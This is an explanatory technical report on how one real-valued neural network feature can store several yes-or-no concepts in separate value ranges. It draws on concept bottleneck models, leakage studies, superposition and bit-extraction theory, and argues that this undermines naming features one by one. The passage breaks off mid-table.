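# How one real-valued feature can encode several yes-or-no concepts, and why this defeats feature-by-feature interpretation

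## Features, concepts and the assumption of one concept per feature

Interpretability research tries to work out what the numbers inside a neural network stand for. Much of it examines one number at a time. A researcher picks a number that the network computes on the way to its answer, looks at which inputs make it large, and gives it a name such as "dog snout" or "bone spur". This works well if each number tracks one nameable thing, but a number with a continuous range of values can encode several yes-or-no properties.

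Each layer of a network takes the list of numbers produced by the previous layer, computes weighted sums of them, usually applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum, and passes the new list on. Bau Lab's course page *Neuron Interpretation* describes a neuron as one unit of a layer, which takes in several inputs and outputs a single scalar. A *feature* is the scalar output of a neuron or of any other single unit inside the network, and it varies from input to input. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), uses the word more loosely for any geometric structure in a layer's values that corresponds to a concept, which may involve many neurons at once. This report uses the narrower sense because its subject is what a single number can encode.

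A *concept* is a property that people can name and label in the data. Many concepts are *near-binary*, meaning clearly present or clearly absent in almost every input, such as whether a bird's wing is red. Others are graded, such as radiologists' scores of how far a knee joint has narrowed. A single feature can encode several near-binary concepts because each concept needs only two values, while the feature can take a continuous range of values.

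A *bottleneck* is a layer, usually a narrow one, through which everything that the later layers use must pass. If it has ten units, those ten numbers are the later layers' only input, so a person who knew what each one meant would know everything the final answer depends on. This makes a bottleneck an obvious place to look for meaning, but its units may not have convenient meanings. When designers train such a network on the final task alone, they fix only the number of units. Training produces whatever ten numbers keep the task error low, and nothing in the procedure ties unit 3 to bone spurs.

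In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained a network of this kind as a control, on knee x-rays, with the severity of arthritis as its only target. It predicted severity about as well with the narrow layer as without it, with typical errors of 0.441 and 0.443 respectively on a grade from 0 to 3. Koh and colleagues then tried to recover ten clinical concepts from the network's layers with linear probes, which are weighted sums fitted after training. The probes had an average error of 0.68, compared with about 0.53 for networks that had received the concept labels during training.

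### Concept bottleneck models

The networks that did receive concept labels are *concept bottleneck models*. The first part of such a model, $g$, predicts the labelled concepts from the input $x$, giving a list of values $\hat{c} = g(x)$ with one unit per concept. The second part, $f$, predicts the task label from those values alone, $\hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$. In the x-ray model, $g$ turns an image into ten numbers for joint space narrowing, bone spurs, calcification and so on, and $f$ turns those numbers into a grade. In a model for bird photographs, $g$ predicts 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape, and $f$ picks one of 200 species. These models require concept labels $c$ only for training.

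Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train the two parts. In *independent* training, $g$ learns to predict the concept labels and $f$ separately learns to predict the task label from the true concept labels. In use, $f$ then receives the predictions of $g$, which it never met in training. *Sequential* training fits $g$ in the same way but fits $f$ afterwards on what $g$ actually outputs, mistakes and all. *Joint* training fits both parts at once by minimising a weighted sum of two losses,

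$$L_Y\big(f(g(x)),\,y\big) \;+\; \lambda\, L_C\big(g(x),\,c\big),$$

where $L_Y$ measures the error on the task, $L_C$ the error on the concepts, and $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts count. As $\lambda$ shrinks to zero the model turns into the task-only control, and Koh and colleagues treat sequential training as the opposite limit, with $\lambda$ going to infinity.

The task error never affects $g$ under independent or sequential training. Under joint training it does, so each concept unit is trained both to match its label and to help predict the answer. On the birds, the joint model got 19.9% of species wrong, which was better than the independent model (24.0%) and the sequential one (24.3%) but worse than the task-only control (17.5%). Koh and colleagues attribute the improvement to the joint model being "allowed to modify the concepts to improve task performance". That explanation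 is reasonable but slightly worrying, because a unit that training has modified to help identify species may no longer mean just "red wing".

### Soft values, hard values and leakage

$g$ can pass concept values to $f$ in several forms. A *soft* value is a real number such as a probability. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the model's confidence that the concept is present. A *hard* value is exactly 0 or 1, usually obtained by thresholding the soft value. Some models instead pass on the logit, the unbounded raw score from which one would compute the probability. Koh and colleagues did this for the sequential and joint bird models.

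A human reader would take soft values of 0.03 and 0.08 both to mean "no red wing", but they are different inputs to $f$, which can use the difference if it happens to correlate with something useful. *Leakage* is information in a concept's feature beyond what the concept's true label contains. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines it more narrowly, as information that helps predict the task label and that the soft values contain but the hard ones don't.

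Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated an extreme case of this. They took images of handwritten digits, removed every four and every five, and trained $g$ on two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". The true answer to both was always no, so the concept labels held no information. They then trained $f$ to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two soft values. Chance accuracy was 50%, but $f$ reached 69%. Because they used sequential training, the task could not have shaped the concept units; $f$, instead, relied on small differences among the "no" answers. *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) reports a version of the same test that compares soft and thresholded values. Accuracy was about 67% with soft values and about 50% with thresholded ones.

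Leaked information can concern the task or the other concepts. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) draw this distinction in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* and illustrate it with a synthetic problem that has two yes-or-no concepts and a task label that is "yes" when at least one of them holds. In a jointly trained soft model with $\lambda = 1$, the values of the unit for concept 1 split into further clumps according to concept 2 and the task label. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the unit labelled "concept 1" followed the task label more closely than it followed concept 1.

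### Polysemantic features and sparse autoencoders

Outside concept bottleneck models, nobody assigns the labels in advance, and researchers meet the same difficulty when they look for a feature's meaning and find several. A *polysemantic* feature responds to several unrelated concepts. The introductory article AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons* shows an image-recognition neuron that activates for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) cites two such neurons in the image classifier ResNet50, one that fires on lipstick and wild boars, and one that fires on clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the idea back to work by Geoffrey Hinton in 1981.

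The most common explanation of polysemanticity is *superposition*. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, propose that a network with more concepts to represent than neurons gives each concept a direction, that is, a pattern of values across many neurons, and lets these directions overlap a little. They trained small networks to compress a list of input properties into a hidden layer with fewer units than properties, and then to reconstruct the list. When all the properties were always active, the networks represented only the most important ones, one per available dimension. When each property was rarely active, the networks represented more properties than the layer had dimensions, with some interference. A neuron in such a layer takes part in many patterns, so it looks polysemantic. The forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* warns against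 confusing this explanation with the observed polysemanticity. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) points out that polysemantic neurons can also arise when a network has enough neurons for its concepts, if the concepts' directions don't line up with individual neurons.

The standard remedy is the *sparse autoencoder*, a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) built dictionaries of up to 34 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. The encoder computes each feature as a weighted sum of the model's activations, with negative results set to zero. The decoder multiplies each feature's value by a fixed direction for that feature and adds the results to rebuild the activations. Training penalises both the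 reconstruction error and the total size of the feature values, and the second penalty keeps most features at zero. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token (a word or piece of a word), and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

Sparse autoencoders reduce the overlap between concepts but don't eliminate it. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) picked out the 80 most active neurons for each of four parts of speech in the language model Gemma-2-2B, and found that around 38% were common to all four. In a sparse autoencoder with 16,000 features, the figure was about 18%. Each of the autoencoder's features is also still a real number, so it has the same capacity to encode several yes-or-no concepts as any other real-valued feature.

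One feature can encode several concepts, with each concept or combination of concepts in its own *value range*, an interval of the feature's values. Such a feature is a *shared feature*. This differs from superposition, where one concept is spread over many features and researchers can hope to recover it by looking along a better direction. A change of direction can't separate the concepts in a shared feature, because a single number has no other direction to look along; one can only stretch, shift or flip it. Both arrangements can occur in the same network, and both make features polysemantic. The usual definitions of polysemanticity don't distinguish them. For example, Barez and colleagues require that a neuron take large values for two distinct concepts and that interventions on those values affect the behaviour tied to each, but they don't specify whether the two sets of values overlap.

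There is evidence that a neuron's values for different concepts often stay at least partly separate. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) recorded neurons in several language models on labelled text and found that each neuron's values for a concept formed a roughly bell-shaped cluster. The clusters overlapped little in the neurons most active on a concept and heavily in the least active ones. Fereidouni and colleagues suggest that a neuron with clearly separate clusters might still count as having one meaning at a time, since its value distinguishes the concepts. That seems fair if the reader knows where the ranges lie, but it doesn't help much if they have only the neuron's name.

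### What a name for a feature assumes

Interpreting a network feature by feature relies on assumptions that researchers often leave unstated, including that each feature corresponds to one concept. Haider and colleagues observe that common methods for interpreting neurons rely on this assumption, explicitly or implicitly, whenever they assign a whole neuron to a concept.

Another assumption is that a higher value means more of the named thing. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) states a version of this under the heading "Intensity as Scaling", where multiplying a feature up or down should represent the same thing at a different intensity. This holds only roughly for real features. Templeton and colleagues found a feature whose highest values were essentially all references to the Golden Gate Bridge, while its weaker values also included similar bridges and other tourist attractions. They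 offer several explanations, including that the value tracks confidence or how central an example is. Either is more or less compatible with the assumption, but a feature whose middle values meant a different concept altogether would violate it.

The last assumption is that changing a feature changes only the thing it is named after. Researchers test this with an *intervention*, in which they set a feature to a chosen value and observe how the output changes. When Templeton and colleagues fixed the bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. This is good evidence that the feature influences talk of the bridge, but weaker evidence that it influences nothing else, which is harder to show. Barez and colleagues give an example that comes close to combining all of these assumptions, a neuron that one could safely call "blue". Its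 value is large whenever the word "blue" appears and near zero otherwise, and manipulating it pushes the output towards or away from blue-related concepts.

People want features like that for practical reasons. Koh and colleagues imagine a radiologist who asks why a model graded a knee as severely arthritic. If the features reliably match their names, she can learn, for example, that the model would not have given that grade if it hadn't judged the joint space too narrow. If the grade is wrong, she can find which concept the model misread. It may, for instance, have mistaken a flaw in the image for a bone spur. She can then correct that value and have the model recompute the grade. In simulations of this correction, supplying the true values of just two concepts cut the error on the x-ray task from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

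All of this depends on the corrected feature encoding only the concept it is labelled with. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the biopsy concepts records, so training may encode that information in their values. A clinician who corrects the tumour grade could then overwrite that information without seeing any sign that anything else had changed.

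A feature is a real number, and a near-binary concept needs only two values. Unless training prevents it, one feature can therefore encode several such concepts by giving each combination its own range of values. No single name then fits the feature, a higher value does not necessarily mean more of any one concept, and changing the feature to adjust one concept can alter the others.

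## How one number stores several concepts and how later layers read them

The smallest case has two concepts, $a$ and $b$, each equal to 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent. Say that $a$ is "red wing" and $b$ is "curved beak", and that the two are independent, so all four combinations occur. One feature can hold both if it takes the value

$$z = \frac{2a + b}{3}.$$

| $a$ | $b$ | $z$ | Value range |
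|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | below 1/6 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/6 to 1/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/2 to 5/6 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | above 5/6 |

Each combination of $a$ and $b$ has its own value of $z$, so $z$ determines both. The value ranges extend halfway to the neighbouring levels, so $a$ and $b$ can still be read correctly when $z$ is slightly off.

If an earlier layer has already computed $a$ and $b$, a single unit with weights 2/3 and 1/3 produces $z$. Recovering $a$ and $b$ from $z$ takes more work, and much more for $b$ than for $a$.

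### Reading the two concepts

Let $H(x)$ be the step function, which is 1 when $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. One threshold in the middle recovers the first concept:

$$a = H\big(z - \tfrac12\big).$$

The second concept is off at 0, on at 1/3, off again at 2/3 and on again at 1. A single threshold gets at least one of these four levels wrong, wherever one puts it. Three thresholds get them all right:

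$$b = H\big(z - \tfrac16\big) - H\big(z - \tfrac12\big) + H\big(z - \tfrac56\big).$$

At $z = 2/3$, for example, the first two steps are on and cancel, while the third is off, so the sum is 0. At $z = 1$, all three are on, so the sum is $1 - 1 + 1 = 1$.

A network can implement each step as a unit in the next layer that receives $z$ and has its own threshold, and the plus and minus signs as weights in the layer after that. The same three units are enough to compute any other function of $a$ and $b$. "Both present" needs only the unit with threshold 5/6, "at least one present" needs only the unit with threshold 1/6, and "exactly one present" is $H(z - \tfrac16) - H(z - \tfrac56)$. Later layers can therefore make full use of $b$ without computing it as a separate number, and a search of those layers for a "curved beak" unit might find nothing.

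Most modern networks use ramps rather than steps. The usual nonlinear function is the ReLU, $\sigma(x) = \max(0, x)$, and two of them make a ramp of width $w$ centred on $t$:

$$R_t(z) = \frac{1}{w}\Big[\sigma\big(z - t + \tfrac{w}{2}\big) - \sigma\big(z - t - \tfrac{w}{2}\big)\Big].$$

This is 0 up to $t - w/2$, climbs in a straight line with slope $1/w$, and stays at 1 from $t + w/2$ onwards. Putting ramps in place of the steps gives

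$$a = R_{1/2}(z), \qquad b = R_{1/6}(z) - R_{1/2}(z) + R_{5/6}(z).$$

These agree exactly with the step versions on the four levels, provided the ramps lie in the gaps between levels. The gaps are 1/3 wide, so a slope of 3 is steep enough. At that slope, the readout of $b$ is a zigzag that rises from 0 to 1, falls back to 0 and rises again. Six ReLU units with small weights are enough.

A network can also find $a$ first and use it to read $b$. Since $z = (2a+b)/3$, $b = 3z - 2a$, so the network can find $a$ with one threshold and compute $3z - 2a$ in the next layer. This replaces three thresholds with one, but it takes an extra layer, and some unit has to carry $z$ forward past the first threshold. It also triples any error in $z$, so an error of 0.05 becomes 0.15. A final threshold at 1/2 would remove that error.

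If the levels were ordered 00, 01, 11, 10 instead, $b$ would switch on at 1/6 and off at 5/6, so it would need only two thresholds. But no order lets every concept have just one. With one threshold each, $k$ concepts divide the line into at most $k + 1$ ranges, while $k$ independent concepts have $2^k$ combinations, which is more than $k + 1$ whenever $k$ is at least 2. At least one concept must therefore switch between on and off more than once as the feature rises, so a higher value can't simply mean more of that concept. This conclusion can fail if the concepts are not independent. For example, when $b$ occurs only together with $a$, only three combinations exist, and one threshold each is enough.

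### More concepts, and how noise limits them

The same scheme extends to $k$ concepts $c_1, \dots, c_k$ by doubling the weight at each place:

$$z = \frac{2^{k-1}c_1 + 2^{k-2}c_2 + \dots + c_k}{2^k - 1}.$$

There are now $2^k$ levels from 0 to 1, with a gap of $1/(2^k - 1)$ between neighbours. The first concept still needs one threshold, the second three and the third seven. The last concept changes value between every pair of neighbouring levels, so it needs $2^k - 1$ thresholds.

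| Concepts | Levels | Gap between levels | Thresholds for the last concept | Error in $z$ must stay below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.333 | 3 | 0.167 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.143 | 7 | 0.071 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.067 | 15 | 0.033 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.00098 | 1,023 | 0.00049 |

If feature values were exact, there would be no limit to $k$. In practice a feature's value varies, because the network's estimate of each concept is imperfect and because things unrelated to the concepts also affect it. Suppose the value can be off by up to 0.05 either way. Each level then spreads into a range 0.1 wide, and neighbouring ranges must not touch. Eleven levels would be exactly 0.1 apart, so a value of 0.05 could have come from the level at 0 or the level at 0.1. The feature can therefore hold at most ten levels, which is enough for three concepts, which need eight, but not for four, which need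 sixteen.

How many concepts a feature can store depends only on the size of the noise relative to the feature's range. The same error of 0.05 on a feature that runs from 0 to 10 would allow a hundred levels, enough for six concepts. Each additional concept requires roughly halving the noise or doubling the range, so capacity grows slowly even under good conditions.

Noise also narrows the gaps between levels, so the ramps must be steeper to fit. With four levels and an error of 0.05, each gap shrinks from 0.333 to 0.233, and the ramps need a slope of at least 4.3. With eight levels and the same error, each gap shrinks from 0.143 to 0.043, and the slope must be at least 23.

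Real noise seldom has a hard limit, so capacity depends on how many mistakes one tolerates. If the error is bell-shaped with a standard deviation of 0.05, a four-level feature gives a wrong reading less than once in a thousand times. With eight levels, a reader would mistake an inner level for another about 15% of the time. Some mistakes also affect more concepts than others. In the four-level code, noise that pushes the value across 1/6 changes only $b$, while noise that pushes it across 1/2 turns "$b$ only" into "$a$ only" and gets both concepts wrong. As noise grows, the last concept becomes unreadable before the others, and the first concept remains readable on most levels long after that.

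### Reading digits one after another

The code above is ordinary binary notation on a different scale. Multiplying $z$ by 3/4 gives $a/2 + b/4$, which in binary is $0.ab$. The code is therefore related to *bit extraction*, a technique from neural network theory. *Three Quantization Regimes for ReLU Networks* (Ou, Schenkel and Bölcskei, 2024) defines bit extraction as using ReLU networks to recover binary strings encoded in real numbers. Theorists developed the technique to measure how many yes-or-no answers a network of a given size can memorise, and later used it to study how well networks approximate functions.

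The simplest version appears in *Optimal Approximation Rates for Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2022) and repeats two piecewise linear operations. The first reads the leading binary digit with a steep ramp that ends at 1/2. The second doubles the number and drops any 1 in front of the point, which moves the remaining digits up a place. For example, 0.101 in binary is 5/8. This is above 1/2, so the first digit is 1. Doubling gives 1.25, and dropping the 1 leaves 0.25. This is below 1/2, so the second digit is 0. Doubling again gives 0.5, so the third digit is 1. For numbers with $n$ digits, the ramp must be narrower than $2^{-n}$, the distance between neighbouring numbers, so that none of these numbers falls on the ramp.

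A hard step unit outputs only 0 or 1, so any other information in the number is lost unless another unit passes it on. *On the expressivity of deep Heaviside networks* (2025) therefore uses two units per layer ("Heaviside" is another name for the step function). One outputs the next digit, and the other passes on the number minus the digits already found. This is the same idea as $b = 3z - 2a$.

A third version, in which the network folds the number line, appears in a 2021 paper. *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* uses the triangle function $\varphi(z) = \sigma(\sigma(2z) - \sigma(4z - 2))$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $z$ goes from 0 to 1/2, then falls back to 0 as $z$ goes from 1/2 to 1. Applying it twice gives two peaks, three times gives four, and $i$ times gives a zigzag that crosses the height 1/2 exactly $2^i$ times. This makes it fairly clear why depth helps.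 The number of times a digit switches between 0 and 1 grows exponentially with its position, and each further fold doubles the number of switches, whereas each extra ReLU in a single layer that reads $z$ adds at most one corner. The network in that paper is only 12 units wide however many digits there are. It works as a lookup table in which one long number holds a list of keys and a second holds a list of values. The network finds the key that matches its input and outputs the corresponding value.

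#### What it costs

*Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) shows how a network can extract $r$ digits at a time instead of one. The unit interval is split into $2^r$ equal parts, and each part has a small detector made of a ramp up at its left end and a ramp down at its right. The part that contains the number determines the number's first $r$ digits. The network then subtracts those digits, scales up the remainder and passes it to an identical block.

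Reading the digits in larger blocks takes less depth but much more width. Yang, Li and Wang (2020), in *Approximation in shift-invariant spaces with deep ReLU neural networks*, show that a network reading $r$ digits at a time can output any chosen digit of a $K$-digit number with width $2^{r+1} + 3$ and depth $4\lceil K/r \rceil + 1$. For twelve digits, reading one at a time takes a width of 7 and a depth of 49, reading three at a time takes a width of 19 and a depth of 17, and reading all twelve at once takes a width of 8,195 and a depth of 5.

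Bartlett and colleagues prove that no design can be both shallow and narrow. Reading the last of $m$ binary digits is the same as telling odd whole numbers from even ones, and between 0 and $2^m - 1$ the answer flips $2^m - 1$ times. A ReLU network's output is made of straight pieces, so it needs roughly that many pieces, and each layer can multiply the number of pieces only by a limited factor. Therefore $m$ can grow no faster than $L \log(W/L)$, where $L$ is the number of layers and $W$ the number of weights and biases. If the depth is fixed, $W$ has to grow exponentially with the number of digits. A better readout of fixed depth would therefore not avoid the exponential growth seen in the table's $2^k - 1$ thresholds.

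The paper's construction contains an example of a shared feature. Its first layer has one unit, which outputs an $m$-digit number. Each digit is the answer to a different yes-or-no question, and the remaining layers pick out the digit for the question that the input specifies.

Finally, the readout is sensitive to small errors in the stored number. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Width is Less Important than Depth in ReLU Neural Networks*, point out that a network which outputs the $i$-th digit must amplify some changes in its input by a factor of about $2^i$. This is because the output must go from 0 to 1 while the input crosses a gap of about $2^{-i}$. The simplest way to do this is with very large weights. In the older constructions, according to Ou and colleagues, the weights grow exponentially with depth, while in their own they grow only with the width. Vardi and colleagues also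 give a version in which no weight exceeds 2 and additional layers amplify the input by repeated doubling. But small weights don't make the readout any more tolerant of noise, because the network as a whole still magnifies an error in its input by the same factor.

#### Why the ranges need gaps

The first binary digit jumps from 0 to 1 when the number reaches 1/2. A ReLU network computes a continuous function, so its output can't jump, and Yang and colleagues conclude that no such network can extract digits correctly on the whole interval. They remove a thin strip just below each point where a digit changes, and prove that the readout is exact everywhere else. Inside a strip, the network may output a value such as 0.4, which is not a binary digit. The output must change more steeply across a narrower strip, so one can shrink the strips but not eliminate them.

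*Deep Network with Approximation Error Being Reciprocal of Width* (2020) adds units that round down to the nearest whole number. Their output jumps, unlike that of ReLUs, and the resulting networks extract many more digits than ReLU networks of the same size. *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth* (2026) uses only ReLUs, and its construction first spaces the inputs apart so that later layers can recover the right label for each one.

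This is also why near-binary concepts suit a shared feature. With two of them, $z$ is almost always close to one of its four levels, and the ramps sit where there is almost no data. A graded concept would fill the gaps between these levels. A network could still give it part of the feature's range, but neighbouring ranges would run into each other, and inputs near the borders would get mixed-up readings.

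#### What the theorems leave open

All of these are existence results. The theorists choose the weights by hand to prove that a network with some ability exists, which does not show that training would find such weights. The most extreme case is the main construction of Vardi and colleagues. They join the leading digits of every value in a layer into one number, which a deep network about ten units wide (or five times the number of inputs, if that is more) decodes to imitate the wide network on all but a small fraction of inputs. For a layer of 100 values with eight binary digits each, that number would have 800 binary digits. The 32-bit numbers common in machine learning hold only 24, so trained networks don't use this construction.

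Vardi and colleagues leave for future work the question of whether standard training more easily finds the narrow, deep version of a function or the wide, shallow one. In their survey *Neural Network Approximation*, DeVore, Hanin and Petrova (2020) argue that the flexibility that lets ReLU networks represent so much also reduces numerical stability and makes good weights harder to find.

However, most of the trouble comes from long codes. For two or three concepts, the readout needs only a handful of units and slopes between 3 and 25, which ordinary training can easily reach. Theory neither rules out nor predicts small digit-like codes in trained networks, so experiments have to settle whether they occur.

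### Counts

A feature can also respond to several concepts without recording which ones are true. Suppose a feature equals $s/3$, where $s = c_1 + c_2 + c_3$ is the number of true concepts among three. It takes the values 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, the same levels as the two-concept code. A threshold at 1/2 gives the majority vote, and the next section describes an experiment with such a vote. But the value is 1/3 whichever one of the three concepts is true, so no later layer can tell which one it is from this feature. If the concepts are independent and each is true half the time, the best guess about any one of them from $s$ is right 75% of the time, compared with 100% for each concept in the two-concept code.

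So researchers can't tell which kind of code a feature uses just by seeing four neat clumps in a plot of its values. They also need the concept labels to check whether each clump contains one combination of concept values or several.

Counts and digit-like codes are both weighted sums and differ only in their weights. For three concepts, weights of 4, 2 and 1 give eight different totals, one for each combination, while equal weights give only four. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, the first concept alone gives the same total as the other two together, so the eight combinations give only seven totals. Weights of 1, 1.1 and 1.2 give eight different totals, but once the feature is scaled to run from 0 to 1, some of them are only 0.03 apart. A later layer could recover all three concepts if the error were below 0.015, but only the count if the error were 0.05. Whether such a feature is a count or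 a code therefore depends on the noise as well as the weights, and a network with a steep enough readout may be using differences that look like noise to a person.

### Graded features

In a *graded* feature, a concept only shifts the average value. Suppose the feature's mean is 0.4 when the concept is absent and 0.5 when it is present, and its values are normally distributed around each mean with a standard deviation of 0.1. The two distributions overlap heavily. If the concept is present half the time, the best threshold, 0.45, classifies only about 69% of cases correctly, and no other readout of this one feature can do better. The concept may still be easy to recover from the whole layer. Thresholding the average of 25 such features with independent noise would classify more than 99% of cases correctly. The information is then spread across many features, and no single feature has separate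 value ranges for the concept's presence and absence.

The neurons that Haider and colleagues recorded in language models seem to be mostly of this kind, though the amount of overlap varies widely. In BERT, 86% of the pairwise comparisons between categories of encyclopaedia articles showed an overlap below 25%. In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, only 4% of the comparisons between emotions did, and 42% showed an overlap above 75%. Haider and colleagues also compared two neurons in GPT-2 that rank among the most active for all four topics of a news dataset. The values of neuron 480 partly separate the topics, while those of neuron 675 overlap completely.

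The measurements by Haider and colleagues also give some indirect evidence about digit-like codes. In the four-level example, the inputs with $b$ present form two clumps, at 1/3 and at 1, and the inputs with only $a$ present lie between them. Haider and colleagues tested whether each neuron's values for a single concept follow one bell curve, accepting a deviation of up to 0.1 between the cumulative distributions. Two equal, tight clumps would deviate by about 0.34 and clearly fail. Between 91% and nearly 100% of the neurons in the Llama model passed, depending on the dataset. This is decent evidence that few of those neurons store those concepts as a late digit, but weaker evidence about shared features in general, because the concepts were mostly alternatives to one another. Each article in the news dataset, for example, has exactly one topic, so a neuron had no combinations of topics to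 encode. The layers tested also had hundreds or thousands of units, which makes it much less necessary to put several concepts into one number than in a narrow bottleneck.

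## Why training produces shared features

Take a network whose bottleneck has two units and whose task depends on two near-binary concepts, $a$ and $b$. It could keep $a$ in one unit and $b$ in the other. It could equally well fill the two units with

$$u = \frac{2a + b}{\sqrt 5}, \qquad v = \frac{2b - a}{\sqrt 5}.$$

Both units are now shared features. As $a$ and $b$ vary, $u$ and $v$ each take four evenly spaced values. The values of $u$ are in the same order as the code $(2a+b)/3$, and one of the values of $v$ is negative. The next layer can recover the concepts from weighted sums of the two units, since $a = (2u - v)/\sqrt5$ and $b = (u + 2v)/\sqrt5$. That layer already computes weighted sums, so it can absorb these coefficients into its weights, and the network's outputs don't change.

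The same holds for any invertible change of code $\varphi$. If the encoder $g$ becomes $\varphi \circ g$ and the later layers $f$ become $f \circ \varphi^{-1}$, then

$$(f \circ \varphi^{-1}) \circ (\varphi \circ g) = f \circ g.$$

The task loss depends on the network only through its outputs, so it is identical for the two versions. Nothing in it favours one concept per feature. The usual penalty on large weights doesn't break the tie in the example above either. The units $u$ and $v$ are the original ones rotated by about 27 degrees, and a rotation leaves the sum of squared weights on both sides of the bottleneck unchanged. (This assumes that the bottleneck applies no nonlinear function to its units. A ReLU would cut off the negative value of $v$.)

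The argument doesn't establish which code gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights during training, will find. It also requires later layers that can undo the change. A single layer of weighted sums can undo a rotation, but if one unit encodes both concepts and the other is idle, the later layers need the thresholds described in the previous section. But almost every rotation gives each unit four distinct values, and only a handful give each unit one concept, so unless something else in training favors those few, it would be a coincidence if training found one of them.

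### Non-identifiability

Statisticians call a quantity *non-identifiable* when the data and the objective don't determine it. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove such a result for networks that learn from unlabelled data. A representation is *disentangled* if each underlying factor of the data, such as an object's position or colour, affects only one learned number. They prove that any two or more independent factors with a continuous distribution have infinitely many invertible re-encodings in which every new factor depends on every old one, while the distribution of the factors, and therefore of the data, stays the same. A method with access only to the data can't tell the original factors from the scrambled ones. A rotation is enough to scramble factors with identical normal (bell-shaped)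 distributions, but for others, such as uniform distributions, the re-encoding has to be nonlinear.

The theorem doesn't rule out disentanglement in practice, because real data may have structure that a well-chosen method can exploit. Locatello and colleagues argue only that researchers should state their assumptions about that structure openly. But when they trained more than 12,000 models, covering six methods and seven data sets, they found that the random seed and the settings mattered more than the method. They also found no way to pick out the good models without labels for the true factors.

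The theorem does not apply directly, because near-binary concepts don't have a continuous distribution and a bottleneck trained on a task gets some labels. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) studies a closer case. The input is a pair of handwritten digits, the label is whether their sum is odd, and the model first predicts two discrete concepts and then the label. The intended concepts are the digits themselves, but a model that maps each digit to "odd" or "even" predicts the label equally well. For digits from 0 to 4, Bortolotti and colleagues counted 64 unintended solutions that fit the labels perfectly if the final rule is fixed in advance, and about 100,000 if the model also learns the rule.

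They also prove that when this count is zero, and the final layer meets a fairly natural condition, every model with the best possible fit learns the intended concepts, up to renaming. Whether a model learns those concepts therefore depends heavily on the task. When the label was the sum itself, which leaves no unintended solutions, a concept bottleneck model trained without any concept labels scored 0.99 out of 1 on the concepts. When the label was only the parity of the sum, a model of the same type scored 0.90 on the labels and 0.09 on the concepts. This is good evidence that task labels alone often fail to determine the concepts. It isn't evidence of shared features, because the models processed each digit separately and so could not mix the two digits. Their typical error was to merge several digit values into one.

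Four conditions make shared features more likely: missing concept labels, joint training, soft outputs and too few units. These conditions often occur together, and the experiments differ in which ones they combine.

### Missing concept labels

In an early demonstration, Mahinpei and colleagues drew three coordinates from a bell curve centred on zero and defined three independent concepts, $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$, as whether each coordinate was positive. The network had to predict whether at least two of the concepts were true. Its inputs were seven nonlinear functions of the coordinates, such as $w + \sin w$ for a coordinate $w$, so it had to compute the signs from these.

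Mahinpei and colleagues trained three concept bottleneck models jointly on 2,000 examples. One had three units, each trained to match a concept. Another had two units, for $c_1$ and $c_2$, and was trained without labels for $c_3$. The last used the same labels as the second but had a third unit that could take any value.

They measured performance by *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" case, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If the two units had carried only the true values of $c_1$ and $c_2$, the best possible AUC on the task would have been 0.875, which one can work out as follows:

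- Half of the "yes" cases have both $c_1$ and $c_2$ true. These rank above every "no" case.
- The other half have exactly one of the two true. These rank above the half of the "no" cases in which neither is true, and tie with the half in which exactly one is. Their average score is $\tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 = 0.75$.
- The AUC is therefore $\tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot 0.75 = 0.875$.

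A separate network trained on the true values of $c_1$ and $c_2$ reached exactly this figure. The two-unit model reached 0.999. Its accuracy was also above 90%, whereas two hard concepts allow only 75%: the answer is certain when they agree, which is half the time, and a coin toss otherwise. (An appendix to the paper puts this ceiling at about 83%, which is a mistake. The network trained on the true values got 75%.)

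So the units for $c_1$ and $c_2$ must have carried information about $c_3$. Mahinpei and colleagues checked this by predicting $c_3$ from each unit's value alone.

| Model | AUC for $c_3$ from the $c_1$ unit | AUC for $c_3$ from the $c_2$ unit |
|---|---|---|
| Third unit trained on $c_3$ | 0.64 | 0.66 |
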